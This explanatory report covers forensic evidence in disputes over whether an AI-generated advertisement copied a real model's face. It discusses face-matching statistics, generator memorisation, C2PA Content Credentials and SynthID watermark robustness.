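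Faces in advertisements are harder to match. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that missed matches depend strongly on image quality, and that poor lighting or a badly placed camera can make them more common for some groups of people. A generator may also change the face. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) generated portraits of 4,991 people who do not exist and used an AI editing tool to place each of them in settings such as a street or a shop. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, a commercial program used in forensic work failed to match 13.2% of the edited pictures with the original portrait.

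A low score is therefore poor evidence that nobody used a photograph, especially if someone meant to change the face. It would be no evidence about a process like Huffer's, which used photographs from a shoot with the faces removed.

The result also depends on the program used. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) compared one collection of generated faces with a set of celebrity photographs. One program matched 0.3% of the generated faces to somebody in the set and another matched 97.4%, although both thresholds were meant to give the same false match rate. An expert who can try several programs and report only one can get almost any answer, so both sides should agree on the programs before anyone runs them.

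### Fifty strangers or one former model

Suppose that a program has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 (an invented figure), and that a brand generates a face without using anyone's photograph. An examiner compares that face with 5 million members of the public and with the 200 models in the brand's own archive. The expected numbers of chance matches are

5,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 50

200 × 1/100,000 = 0.002.

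Software would match about fifty strangers with the advertisement even though their photographs weren't used to make it. A match in the archive would occur by chance in only about one in 500 such cases.

Comparing the face in the advertisement with the models in the brand's archive is more informative than comparing it with a stranger who comes forward. A stranger comes forward because he looks like the face, so his resemblance is no surprise. The models are in the archive because they once worked for the brand, which has nothing to do with the new face. The brand also had their photographs.

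The same match can therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on how many people were compared. Suppose there is an even chance that someone made the advertisement from a photograph of one of the people in the comparison, and that a face made this way passes the threshold 60% of the time. A match is then 60,000 times as probable for the person in the source photograph as for anyone else (0.6 divided by 0.00001). If the comparison covers 5 million people, each starts with a 1 in 10 million chance of being the source, and a match raises that chance only to about 0.6%. If it covers 200 models, each starts with a 1 in 400 chance, and a match raises it to more than 99%.

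Borsukiewicz and colleagues found chance matches like these in real data. They took nine collections of generated faces and searched large sets of photographs for the real face most similar to each one, using a threshold meant to give a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. In two of the sets, nearly every generated face matched a real one, even when the generator had never been exposed to the photographs. They call this "phantom leakage". One of those two sets contains 494,000 photographs, so at that rate each generated face would match about 494 of them by chance. Chance could also explain a match when someone announces that software has identified the person in an advertisement, as happened in the Shein dispute of 2025.

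The number of generated faces matters as much as the number of people. If the brand made 1,000 different faces and the examiner compares each with all 200 models, the 200,000 comparisons should produce about two chance matches. Pictures of the same generated face don't count separately. A brand can reuse one face across its website for a consistent look, so the many pictures that resemble Lin may be a single coincidence.

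Lin had never worked for Life8, so he was not in its archive. The right group in his case is the people whose pictures Life8 or its supplier had, for example in model agency portfolios or a folder of reference images. If an examiner found a folder with photographs of 30 men and Lin was one of them, a match would be very strong evidence. A match is weak evidence if the group is everyone with photographs online, and Lin then needs evidence other than the resemblance.

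### Why generated faces may break the arithmetic

The figure of 0.002 is right only if a generated face resembles a given model no more often than a random stranger would. That may not be true, because a false match rate is an average over many pairs of people, and some pairs are much more likely to be falsely matched than others. On photographs of real people, the commercial program that Geradts tested wrongly matched East Asian faces about four times as often as White ones. So the same score is weaker evidence for a Taiwanese complainant than for a White European one, unless the examiner adjusts for the difference.

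Generated faces can also cluster around common types. Geradts made "twins" by giving a generator the same description twice with different seeds. At a threshold where 1 in 1,000 pairs of different people should match, the programs matched 47–66% of the twins. He also had to discard many candidates as near-duplicates, including 70% of the West African faces and 26% of the Northern European ones from one generator. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) found the same tendency without deliberate twins, with about 6% of pairs of faces from the generator HiDream counting as the same person.

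An invented example shows how clustering could affect the archive comparison. Suppose that 1% of people have a face close to a type that the generator often produces, and that each of them matches a generated face 1 time in 1,000, while everyone else almost never does. The average match rate is still 1 in 100,000. But if all 200 models in the archive are of that type, the expected number of chance matches is 0.2 instead of 0.002. The comparison would then produce a false match in almost one case in five, rather than one in 500.

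Models may well be close to such a type. Brands hire them for a particular look, generators learn from fashion photographs, and the person who writes the prompt usually wants that look again. However, the results about twins and pairs compare generated faces with each other, not with real people. The evidence on whether generated faces also crowd around real people is more reassuring. In six of the nine collections that Borsukiewicz and colleagues studied, the generated people were no closer to their nearest real person than real people are to theirs.

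An examiner can correct for part of the problem by comparing the advertisement with a control group as well as with the complainant. If the scores against the control group have mean m and standard deviation d, the adjusted score is

z = (s − m) / d.

Suppose Lin's photograph scores 0.55 against the advertisement. If the closest faces in the control group average 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.05, his adjusted score is 2, which is unremarkable because the advertisement shows a common type of face. If they average 0.20 with the same standard deviation, his adjusted score is 7, and he is far closer than anyone else. In Geradts's tests on simulated video, a correction of this kind reduced the distortion between ancestry groups from a factor of about 5.6 to about 2.3. The best control group for a dispute like Lin's would be other Taiwanese male models of his age, because they share the look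 the brand wanted.

Forensic laboratories often report a likelihood ratio along with the score, but they usually use it to assess whether two photographs show the same person. Because a generated face is not a photograph of anyone, the examiner has to assess instead whether the tool received Lin's portrait. This requires the same test as in the Huffer example, with one set of images made from the portrait and one made without it.

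### Tattoos, scars and freckles

A copied tattoo is usually stronger evidence than a similar face because there are so many ways for a tattoo to be different. Someone with no picture of Lin has no reason to put his particular design at that spot on his neck. Suppose that 1 in 100 generated male models has a visible neck tattoo, and that 1 in 50 of those tattoos is close enough to Lin's in design and position to pass for it. A tattoo like his would then appear by chance in 1 picture in 5,000. If a tool that receives his photograph keeps the tattoo half the time, the likelihood ratio is

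0.5 / 0.0002 = 2,500.

These figures are invented too. The tattoo is also useful because face comparison programs normally crop the picture tightly around the face, so a mark on the neck doesn't affect the score. The tattoo's ratio can therefore be multiplied by the ratio for the face, provided the two are otherwise independent. They may not be fully independent, since a prompt for a streetwear model could make both a certain kind of face and a neck tattoo more likely.

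The program has already compared the bump on Kieback's nose and the shape of her eyebrows as part of her face, so counting them separately would use the same evidence twice. Her freckles could add evidence if their arrangement matches. Many people have freckles, and a generator can add them to any face to make the skin look natural, but a dozen in the same places as hers would be hard to explain by chance. A scar can be stronger evidence still, since it usually comes from an accident and few advertisers would ask for one.

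An examiner still has to compare the tattoos' lines, their size and their distance from the ear and collar. Generators often turn tattoos into meaningless squiggles, and a person with a tattoo may see his own design in them. Some tattoos are also standard designs that many people have. A mark on the wrong side doesn't rule out a copy, because image tools can flip a picture and phones often save selfies as mirror images.

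Uneven eyelids are not rare, so Lin's add little to the case that the face is his. But his eyelids are no longer uneven, which means that any source photograph must date from before his operation. That narrows the search to older pictures and to the clients and agencies that received them.

### When the generator has seen the person before

A generated picture can resemble someone even if nobody uploaded their photograph. The resemblance may be chance, or the generator may have learned from pictures of that person. In the second case, the brand may sincerely but wrongly call the resemblance a coincidence. Researchers call it memorisation when a generator reproduces its training pictures. Borsukiewicz and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Carlini and others that extracted training images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise. The risk of memorisation is greatest for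 pictures that occur many times in the training data, such as a celebrity's publicity portrait.

*Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) compared six collections of generated faces with the photographs used to train the generators and found very similar pictures in all six. But high similarity alone isn't enough to separate memorisation from chance, as phantom leakage shows. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) also describes pairs of generated faces that looked like different people but consistently received very high similarity scores from software.

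Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore devised a test that allows for ordinary resemblance. They measured how close each generated person was to the nearest real person in a set of photographs, and how close each real person was to the nearest other real person. Their score is the percentage of comparisons in which the generated person is closer to their nearest match than the real person is to theirs. A score of 50 means generated people resemble real ones as much as real people resemble each other, and a higher score is a sign that the generator copied identities.

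Three of the nine collections scored above 50: IDNet at 57, SFace2 at 69 and CemiFace at 93. CemiFace scored 93 against the photographs its makers had used to steer the generator towards particular identities. Copies of real photographs in the collection partly explain that score, but without them it was still 89. Against the photographs on which the generator had trained, CemiFace scored only 44. For IDNet and SFace2, the developers had used real people's identities as labels during training. This suggests that a generator is much more likely to copy a person when someone directs it towards that person than when the person is merely in the training data.

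*FaceKit* (2026), a toolkit for research on rare diseases, includes a generator trained on photographs of patients. When the threshold for a match was set so that 1% of other real photographs matched one of those patients, fewer than 0.2% of the generated faces did. In most of the collections that Borsukiewicz and colleagues examined, fewer than 5% of generated pictures were close mainly to one real person. The ten real photographs nearest to a generated picture usually showed six to eight different people.

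The generators tested were research systems with known training data. Companies often don't disclose what their commercial generators were trained on, so outsiders can't run the same test on them. A person's name in a prompt can also work like an identity label, which makes a well-known person easier to reproduce than an obscure one.

A brand that blames the training data can still test that explanation. If the generator memorised a photograph of Lin, the advertisement should closely resemble a particular published picture, and the same prompt should produce him again more often than chance. Memorisation would also have to explain the tattoo and the old eyelids as well as the face. If the tattoo matches in design and not just in position, it is more likely that someone gave the tool a photograph of him or a description written from one. To test for memorisation, an examiner has to know which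 generator made the picture, which some tools record in the image file.

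## Content Credentials: a signed history attached to the file

Some image tools record their name in the metadata of every file they make. Metadata is the information stored beside the picture, and an examiner can read it in seconds with free software. Ordinary metadata is easy to falsify, so camera and software companies have developed a signed kind that reveals later changes.

### EXIF and IPTC fields

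Cameras and phones write EXIF fields, which usually give the make and model, the exposure, the date and time, and sometimes the GPS position. IPTC fields are named after the International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets technical standards for news media. They hold details that people or programs add later, such as a caption, the photographer's name and a copyright notice. Both kinds can help in a dispute over origin. For example, if a brand says AI made a picture from text alone but the file lists a lens and a shutter speed, a photograph probably went into it.

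The IPTC field Digital Source Type records how an image was made. It originally described how an image was scanned, and IPTC later expanded it to cover generated media. IPTC recommends that AI image tools set it to "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". IPTC's *New Digital Source Type term added to support inpainting* introduced a separate value for composites with AI-made parts, such as a photograph with a repainted area. A brand whose advertisement has the composite value will struggle to argue that the whole picture came from a prompt. Neither value identifies the source images or the person shown.

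Nothing protects these fields, and free programs can change or delete any of them without altering the picture. *IPTC releases technical guidance for creating and editing metadata, including DigitalSourceType* (Fomin, 2023) introduced a public guide to reading and writing them. In a dispute over a face, the brand may want the file to carry an AI mark, although people usually worry that someone will delete one. A company that copied a model's photograph could add the AI value to support its story that no real person was involved. An unsigned field is therefore most convincing when it contradicts the account of whoever controlled the file.

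### How the signature protects the record

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is a standards group that Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021. Version 2.3 of its technical specification (C2PA, 2026) defines Content Credentials, which are signed metadata recording an image's history.

A credential starts with assertions, which are individual statements about the picture, such as that a certain camera took it or that someone cropped it. A thumbnail, or small copy of the picture, can also be an assertion. The software that writes the credential sorts assertions into "created" ones, which the signer vouches for, and "gathered" ones, which came from somewhere else. If an agency employee types "no real person depicted" into a form, the software should list the statement as gathered. The signature then shows that the statement was in the record,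 but the signer does not vouch for it.

One assertion contains a hash of the image file, the same kind of short string that an examiner uses to compare files. The software leaves the credential itself out of this calculation, because the credential is still unfinished. It then hashes every assertion and lists the results in a document called the claim. Finally, it signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. In symbols:

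h = H(image file without the credential)

C = [H(a₁), H(a₂), …, H(aₙ)]

s = Sign(k, C)

Here H is the hash function, a₁ is the assertion that contains h, C is the core of the claim, k is the private key and s is the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check s but cannot use that key to produce a new signature.

If someone removes a freckle from the picture after the signing, the file's hash is no longer h. If they also edit a₁ to contain the new hash, a₁ no longer matches the claim. If they correct the claim as well, the signature fails, and they can't repair it without the private key. But they can throw away the whole credential and sign a new one with their own key, so a checker also needs to know who owns the signing key.

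A certificate is a document in which a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to a particular signer. Websites prove their identity in the same way, and C2PA (2025) says the group deliberately built on established methods. The C2PA publishes a Trust List of authorities whose certificates checkers should accept. A credential is "valid" if its signature is sound and the certificate was in force. To be "trusted", it must also have a certificate from an accepted authority, so a credential signed with a self-made certificate can be valid but not trusted. Users may add authorities of their own, so two checkers can disagree about whether the same file is trusted.

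The signer is usually a camera or a program. Since version 2.0, published in January 2024, the Trust List has been intended for certificates issued to hardware and software. A signature can help show which tool made an advertisement, but it usually does not identify who ordered it. *Identity Assertion*, an add-on from the Creator Assertions Working Group, lets a named person or organisation sign selected statements separately. A brand that signed in its own name would find it harder to blame a stranger for the image.

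An independent time-stamping authority can countersign the signature, which proves that the signature existed by a certain time. The picture can't have been made after that time, so no later portrait can be its source. Without a trusted timestamp, a credential stops being valid when its certificate expires or is revoked. The signer can also enter its own time of signing, but no outsider has confirmed that time.

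### Ingredients

When a program opens or adds an existing picture, it can record that picture as an ingredient and copy in the picture's credential. Every standard credential must include an entry for either creating a new picture or opening an existing one. If an advertisement supposedly came from a text prompt, an "opened" entry would need an explanation. A "created" entry is less informative, because a generator can create a new picture from someone's portrait.

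C2PA's July 2026 guidance, *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content*, covers how to mark the regions of a picture that AI changed. It also includes a chapter on capturing the "AI Generation Recipe", which lists the inputs to a generator as "inputTo" ingredients. Lin Guanyi needed this kind of record from Life8, since it would show directly whether anyone had given the tool a picture of him.

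The final file usually contains the ingredient's credential but not the ingredient itself, so the program checks the ingredient when someone adds it and saves the result. According to a C2PA explainer, nobody can fully repeat this check from the final file alone. But an examiner who obtains the photographer's original can compare it with the hash in the ingredient's credential. The comparison works even if someone later cropped the photograph or cut out the face, because the credential keeps the hash of the unedited picture.

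### One advertisement from camera to feed

In an invented example, a photographer shoots a model called Mara in a raincoat. An agency later uses an AI editor to replace her head with a generated one, guided by a portrait of another model, Ines. A designer adds a slogan, and the brand publishes the result on a social platform.

| Step | What the file's record contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
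| Camera photographs Mara | Camera details, a thumbnail, the hash, the signature and perhaps a trusted timestamp | Mara's name and the terms of her booking |
| AI editor replaces the head | Mara's photograph as an ingredient, the AI edit and, if the editor records inputs, Ines's portrait | Ines's name and any work on the portrait in other programs |
| Design program exports the advertisement | The slogan and resizing, with both earlier credentials | Anything the designer has removed |
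| Platform publishes it | Often nothing in the copy that viewers can save, though an AI label may appear beside the post | Most or all of the history |

The exported file is the best evidence because it shows that the advertisement started as a photograph that AI later changed. If the camera's credential still includes its thumbnail, the file also contains a small picture of Mara with her own face. In a dispute like Huffer's, such a thumbnail could identify the model whose body the agency used.

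The record can fail well before the advertisement reaches the platform. If the designer exports the advertisement from a program that does not support credentials, the program may drop the record, or it may leave the old record in a changed file, so that the hash no longer matches the file. A mismatch is evidence that something changed after the last signature, but it doesn't show whether the change was a new face or a smaller file size.

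Like a rerun, the record can miss Ines's portrait if someone used it in an earlier step. If the agency had already turned her portrait into a synthetic face with an unrelated tool, the record would list that face as an ingredient with no known history. Every entry would be true, but none would mention Ines. The C2PA's explainer describes a similar gap with cropping. If someone crops a picture in an unsupported program and then brings it back into a supported one, the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop, although the record may have no separate entry for it.

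The designer can also remove some information on purpose, which the standard calls redaction. When one picture becomes an ingredient of another, software may delete certain assertions from the earlier picture's credential, including a thumbnail or the entry for one of that picture's own ingredients. The software must record what kind of assertion it deleted, and it may not delete the list of actions or the hash that ties the credential to the picture. An examiner who finds such a record should ask for the unredacted version. But someone who wants to hide a source can strip out the whole credential and start again from a flat picture, which leaves no record of the removal.

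Version 2.3 recommends that software declare whether its list of actions is complete. If the agency's editing software declared its list complete and the head replacement isn't on it, the record is false. Without that declaration, the record may only be incomplete.

### What a valid signature proves

A trusted signature proves that someone or something with a particular key signed the record, and that neither the record nor the protected part of the file has changed since. The C2PA's explainer states that credentials do not indicate whether the recorded history is "true". The record's accuracy depends on how the signer learned each fact. An editing program can reliably record that a user ran its repainting tool, because the program did the work, but it has no comparable way to verify that a model consented.

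The signer doesn't necessarily vouch for all the information in a signed file. For example, the hash can cover an EXIF field with a GPS position, which makes later changes detectable but doesn't correct a position that was wrong before signing. Under the specification, the signer isn't responsible for the position's accuracy unless it also included the position among its created assertions.

Credentials are also much better evidence that a picture was used than that it wasn't. If the record lists an ingredient with the same hash as Ines's portrait, someone almost certainly gave the editing program that portrait, because ordinary editing software isn't designed to make up inputs. If her portrait isn't listed, the agency could still easily have used it in another program first.

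The signing process also does not determine whose face is in a picture. An ingredient might be called "portrait_07", and someone still has to recognise the person in it. A caption could name her, but people type captions, so the software should normally list the name as a gathered assertion.

Most viewers will see very little of a file's signed history. The C2PA recommends that platforms first display an icon showing that a credential exists and whether it passed the checks, then a short summary with details such as who signed it and how the picture originated. A complainant who sees only the icon may think that someone has verified the brand's story. She should save the original file, if she can get it, and open the full record in a checking program.

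### The Nikon Z6III, 2025

A signature is also only as reliable as the device that makes it. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware for the Z6III, its first camera to support the Nikon Authenticity Service, which adds Content Credentials to photographs. The company aimed the service mainly at media organisations and at photographers whose work has to be trustworthy.

The photographer Adam Horshack soon showed that the camera could sign an image it had not captured. The signature was genuine, but the record falsely presented the picture as that camera's own photograph. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September, eight days after the release. It suspended the service the next day with a notice that did not describe the flaw, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025).

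Later that month Nikon emailed its registered users to say it would stop issuing certificates. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* published the text. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon also confirmed it would revoke every certificate already issued. This was sensible, since outsiders could not tell which signatures to believe, but it also cast doubt on genuine photographs. The service had still not returned by early 2026, according to SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026*, a post on a software agency's blog.

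Revocation did not immediately solve the problem. Other checking sites went on accepting the falsified images, heise online's *Photo news* reports, and PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) argued that the fix also depended on others. This can happen partly because, under the specification, a checker that skips the revocation test or cannot reach the revocation service reports this as information, not as a failure. The standard also bases validity on whether a certificate was in force at the time of signing, so a revocation that takes effect later may not affect a picture with an earlier trusted timestamp.

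This matters when a brand answers a complaint with a signed camera file showing a different model. The file is better evidence than an unsigned one, but an examiner should check directly whether the certificate has been revoked and look for known faults in that camera. Checking the frames taken before and after it is a good second test, because a consistent shoot is harder to fake than a single picture.

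### Which cameras, phones and generators write credentials

The C2PA said in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. That figure doesn't show how many advertisements have a usable record. Publicis Groupe became the first advertising holding company on the C2PA's steering committee in 2023. TikTok joined the committee in July 2026, according to a C2PA announcement (2026).

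Camera makers have concentrated on news. Canon (2026) began offering its system for news organisations in May 2026, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It supports two models, the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, and it issues certificates and adds trusted timestamps. Google's Pixel 10 phone signs photographs as its camera app takes them, and Samsung's Galaxy S25 phone adds credentials to pictures edited with its AI tools.

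A fashion photographer may therefore produce unsigned files even with excellent equipment, so a missing credential on a brand's original photograph is almost no evidence against the brand. A missing credential is more informative when the brand attributes the picture to a generator that normally signs its output. OpenAI's tools and Google's Gemini attach C2PA credentials, while Meta AI uses the ordinary IPTC field, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. Even then, the examiner needs the file as the generator delivered it, because any later program could have removed the record.

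### What platforms do with the record

The same IPTC article reports a March 2026 test by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, of whether social platforms labelled the output of AI tools. The test updated one from October 2025. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models. LinkedIn also recognised everything from Google but nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognised material from OpenAI and Meta but missed Google's. Instagram labelled some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise.

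The differences come partly from the platforms' software. Instagram appears to read the IPTC field but not C2PA credentials, while LinkedIn does the opposite. OpenAI and Google also use different versions of the C2PA standard, and Pinterest's software could interpret only OpenAI's simpler records. A brand can therefore upload the same advertisement file to two platforms and get an AI label on only one, so a missing label is weak evidence that a picture is a photograph.

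A platform's label doesn't show that the file still carries its credential. *Content Credentials (C2PA)*, an article on the marketing company Make Influence's site, says that most large platforms remove the credential when they recompress an upload, even if they have just used it to choose a label. It cites a June 2026 analysis by the think tank RAND, which concluded that the system depends on every link from capture to display. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* also says that platforms commonly strip metadata, despite adoption by companies such as LinkedIn and TikTok. The initiative promotes Content Credentials, so it has little reason to exaggerate this weakness.

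Social media sites were removing image metadata before AI advertising existed. IPTC's *Many social media sites still remove image rights information from photos* describes an early test of 15 sites, ten of which removed at least some metadata from downloaded images. Platforms recompress pictures to save space and to fit different screens, so a missing record is normal and rarely a sign of concealment. A screenshot carries none of the original's record because it is a new file made by the viewer's device.

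A complainant who saves the advertisement from her feed may therefore get a copy without Content Credentials, while the platform or the brand still has the original upload with its full history. She should note the advertisement's web address, account and date, and promptly ask both companies to keep the original file.

### Finding a lost credential

It is sometimes possible to recover a credential after a platform has removed it, if an online store holds a copy. One way to find the copy is to compute a fingerprint, a description of the picture's appearance that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the file, and compare it with the fingerprints of registered pictures. Another is to read an invisible watermark, a signal in the pixels that can hold a reference to the stored record. The US National Security Agency's *Content Credentials* (2025), written with Australian, Canadian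 and British agencies, describes how these methods add two layers of protection to the embedded record.

*Adobe Content Credentials check-in* (2024) describes an October 2024 test in which Adobe's checking site found a picture's missing record after the tester uploaded the picture and pressed a button to search for possible matches. The tester called this essentially a best-case scenario, since nobody had tried to hide the use of AI. Few viewers would do this for every advertisement, but someone who sees her own face in one has a good reason to try.

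A recovered record is weaker evidence than an embedded one whose hash matches. The specification forbids software from treating a fingerprint or watermark as a substitute for the hash, because different versions of a picture can share either one. An advertisement with a replaced head may be similar enough to the original photograph for a search to return the photograph's record. Anyone who accepted that record uncritically would conclude that the advertisement was unaltered. The same result would still help Mara, since it would lead her from the advertisement to the shoot it came from. The examiner should compare the two pictures before deciding which version the record describes.

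A search that finds nothing shows very little, because the brand may never have stored a copy or may have stored it with a service the checker does not search.

### Privacy

A detailed history can expose people who need protection. The time, place and camera recorded for a photograph of a protest could help the police find whoever took it. If a camera uses one certificate for all its pictures, anyone who identifies the owner from one picture may be able to link the rest to the same person. The problem is milder in advertising. Mara may have agreed to appear in the campaign without showing her face, and would not want a thumbnail of it inside every copy.

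The C2PA replies that credentials are optional and that people can control much of what goes into them. Its specification strongly encourages software makers to let users decide whether to include certain data. The core standard does not require anyone's name, and version 2.0 removed features that had identified people. Redaction can also protect someone after a file has been signed. In the explainer's example, a human rights organisation deletes details about a person who filmed police violence, and a court can still verify the footage.

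This works well for a photographer or publisher who controls the file. It helps a model less, because a brand can use the same controls to leave her portrait out of the record without asking her. The brand can more easily serve both interests if it publishes a redacted copy and keeps the complete one. The public then doesn't see Mara's face, but an examiner can still find out whose photographs went into the advertisement.

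## SynthID: an invisible mark in the pixels

An invisible watermark in the pixels is more likely than metadata to survive publication, because platforms that strip a file's metadata leave the picture in place. The best-known watermark for AI images is SynthID, which Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2023), launched in August 2023. Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos with it by October 2026, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026).

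A watermark gives much less detail than Content Credentials. It can link a picture to a company's AI tools, but it doesn't record edits or source images. Its advantage in a dispute is that a complainant can often test the copy she saved from her feed.

### How one network writes the mark and another reads it

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of two neural networks. The encoder marks a finished picture by changing its pixel values too slightly to see. The decoder gives any picture a score, which is high if the mark is there.

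The developers train the two networks together. In each round the encoder marks a picture, and a program then crops, compresses or recolours the result at random. The decoder examines the damaged copy, along with pictures that have no mark. When it gets an answer wrong, the training program adjusts both networks. The encoder gradually learns to write patterns that survive the damage, and the decoder learns to find them. In simplified form, training looks for the encoder f and decoder g that

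minimise the average error of g on T(f(x)) and T(x), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here x is the original picture, T is a random change such as a crop, d measures how different two pictures look, and ε is the largest difference the developers allow. The encoder computes a new pattern for each picture rather than adding a fixed stamp.

The mark can also carry a payload, a short string of hidden bits (ones and zeros). SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partner companies, fits 136 bits into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

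Invisibility, robustness and payload trade off against each other. If the developers raise ε, the encoder can write a stronger pattern that survives more distortion and holds more bits, but viewers may start to see it. A longer payload is harder to recover intact from a damaged picture. Logos, flat colours and smooth gradients leave few places to hide a signal, and Gowal and colleagues note that a company can choose not to mark nearly uniform images. Most fashion pictures have enough hair, skin and fabric to avoid this problem.

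People had to judge whether the mark was invisible, because automatic measures missed flaws that viewers found obvious. During development, the team compared marked and unmarked versions side by side, aiming for a mark so hard to see that they could do little better than guess which version had it. For the published comparison, outside raters looked for visible flaws in 1,000 generated images, with and without marks. SynthID-O added the fewest flaws of the methods tested. StegaStamp, an older method that withstands noise and compression very well, added the most.

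The encoder marks finished pictures and needs no information about the generator, so other companies can add SynthID to their own tools. One detector can then read marks on pictures from many generators.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

A simplified example, which is not SynthID's own design, shows how a hidden signal leads to a yes or a no. Suppose that every marked image contains the same 100 secret bits. The detector reads 100 bits from any picture it receives and counts how many match the secret ones. In an unmarked picture each bit matches by luck half the time, so about 50 match. The chance that 75 or more match is

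P(M ≥ 75) = [C(100,75) + C(100,76) + … + C(100,100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000003,

where M is the number of matches and C(100,k) is the number of ways to choose k bits from 100. That is about 3 in 10 million.

The threshold has to be strict because people check so many pictures. Constantin reports that people make more than a million requests a day through Google's checks in Search, the Gemini app and Chrome. If every picture were unmarked, a threshold of 75 would produce about two false alarms a week, while a threshold of 60 would produce about 28,000 a day.

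With a strict threshold, the detector still misses few marked images while the mark is in good condition. If handling the image makes the detector misread each bit with a probability of 10%, about 90 bits still match, and the detector misses only about 4 marked images in a million. At 25%, about 75 bits match, and it misses nearly half. A mark can therefore weaken considerably with almost no effect on the result, but further damage quickly makes detection unreliable.

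SynthID's decoder has a separate score for whether a mark is present, so it doesn't need to read the payload first. Real bits also don't behave like fair coins, as Gowal and colleagues point out, so nobody can calculate the false positive rate from a formula like the one above. They propose measuring it on a comparison set of unmarked pictures. If the set has n pictures and m of them score at least as high as the disputed one, then

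p = (1 + m) / (n + 1).

If none of 9,999 comparison pictures scores as high, p is 1 in 10,000. To support a figure of 3 in 10 million this way, a developer would need more than 3 million comparison pictures. The same calculation on a set of marked pictures shows whether a score is too low for a marked image. A detector that runs both tests can return no verdict when neither result is clear, and it then makes sense to look for a better copy of the advertisement.

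### What ordinary handling does to the mark

Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 photographs with SynthID-O and applied 30 common changes to them. They set the decoder to wrongly flag, on average, 0.1% of unmarked pictures under the harshest versions of those changes. The table gives the share of marks the decoder found and, in the last column, the share of payload bits it read correctly.

| Kind of change | Marks found, random strength | Marks found, harshest strength | Bits read correctly, harshest strength |
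|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.93% |
| Overlays, such as text or a logo | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.99% |
| Quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.49% |
| Spatial, such as cropping or rotation | 99.98% | 99.97% | 99.77% |
| Noise | 99.98% | 99.96% | 97.63% |
| Several changes combined | 99.96% | 98.06% | 89.46% |
| All groups together | 99.98% | 99.72% | 98.07% |

The best rival method found 83% of its marks when every change was at its harshest. Based on these figures, a designer who crops a marked picture, adds a slogan and saves it as a smaller file will almost never destroy the mark.

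Screenshots and retouching are harder to assess. A screenshot usually resizes and recompresses a picture, so the row for combined changes is probably the closest guide. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that watermarks can survive screenshots better than metadata does, but gives no rate. The colour results cover the simplest retouching, such as a change of brightness or a filter, but not repainting skin by hand or replacing a jacket. The effect of those edits probably depends on how much of the marked picture is left.

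Google DeepMind ran these tests on its own product, and it tested the partner version, not the one in Google's services. *Beyond Generation* (2026), however, cites work by Han and others finding that even basic alterations can weaken SynthID's signal. Both findings can be true, because a weakened signal may still be far above the threshold. OpenAI's help page on provenance signals lists compression, cropping, noise and format conversion among the things that can degrade a mark.

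Tests of a different watermark show why outside checks are useful. In July 2026 Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image, with its own invisible mark, Content Seal. Meta said the mark would survive cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots, according to *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds* (Yildirim, 2026). Reuters reporters tested this within days (Vyas and Davis, 2026, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped images*). Meta's detector recognised all 40 of their uncropped pictures. It recognised only 45% after they cropped the pictures to a half or a third of their original size, according to *Meta a créé un outil pour détecter les images générées par IA* (Clubic, 2026). Yildirim gives the share recognised as 55%, but also writes that the tool missed more than half, which agrees with Clubic's figure. Advertisers routinely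 crop pictures to fit different screens, so this weakness would matter in many disputes.

People have also removed invisible watermarks from images and copied them onto unmarked ones, although Google maintained in May 2026 that no known removal method worked on SynthID, according to *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*.

### Which generators add a mark

For most of its history SynthID covered only Google's own output. In May 2026 Google announced that OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice AI company ElevenLabs were adopting it. Google was already working with the chip maker NVIDIA to mark video from NVIDIA's Cosmos models. In July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) added Apple to the list of partners.

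| Image generator | Mark in the pixels | Where the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini and Imagen | SynthID | SynthID Detector, Gemini app |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT, Codex and API | SynthID, since May 2026 | SynthID Detector, OpenAI's checker |
| Kakao's AI tools | SynthID | SynthID Detector |
| Apple's AI tools | Apple is a SynthID partner | Google promised support "soon" in October 2026 |
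| Meta's Muse Image | Content Seal, since July 2026 | Meta's checker |
| Stable Diffusion on a user's own computer | Depends on the software that runs it | No general checker |

A test that finds no SynthID mark would not rule out ChatGPT as the source of the advertisement that Melanie Kieback complained about in February 2026, because OpenAI added the marks three months later. OpenAI warns on its help page that coverage still varies by product, model, file type and how the user exports the image.

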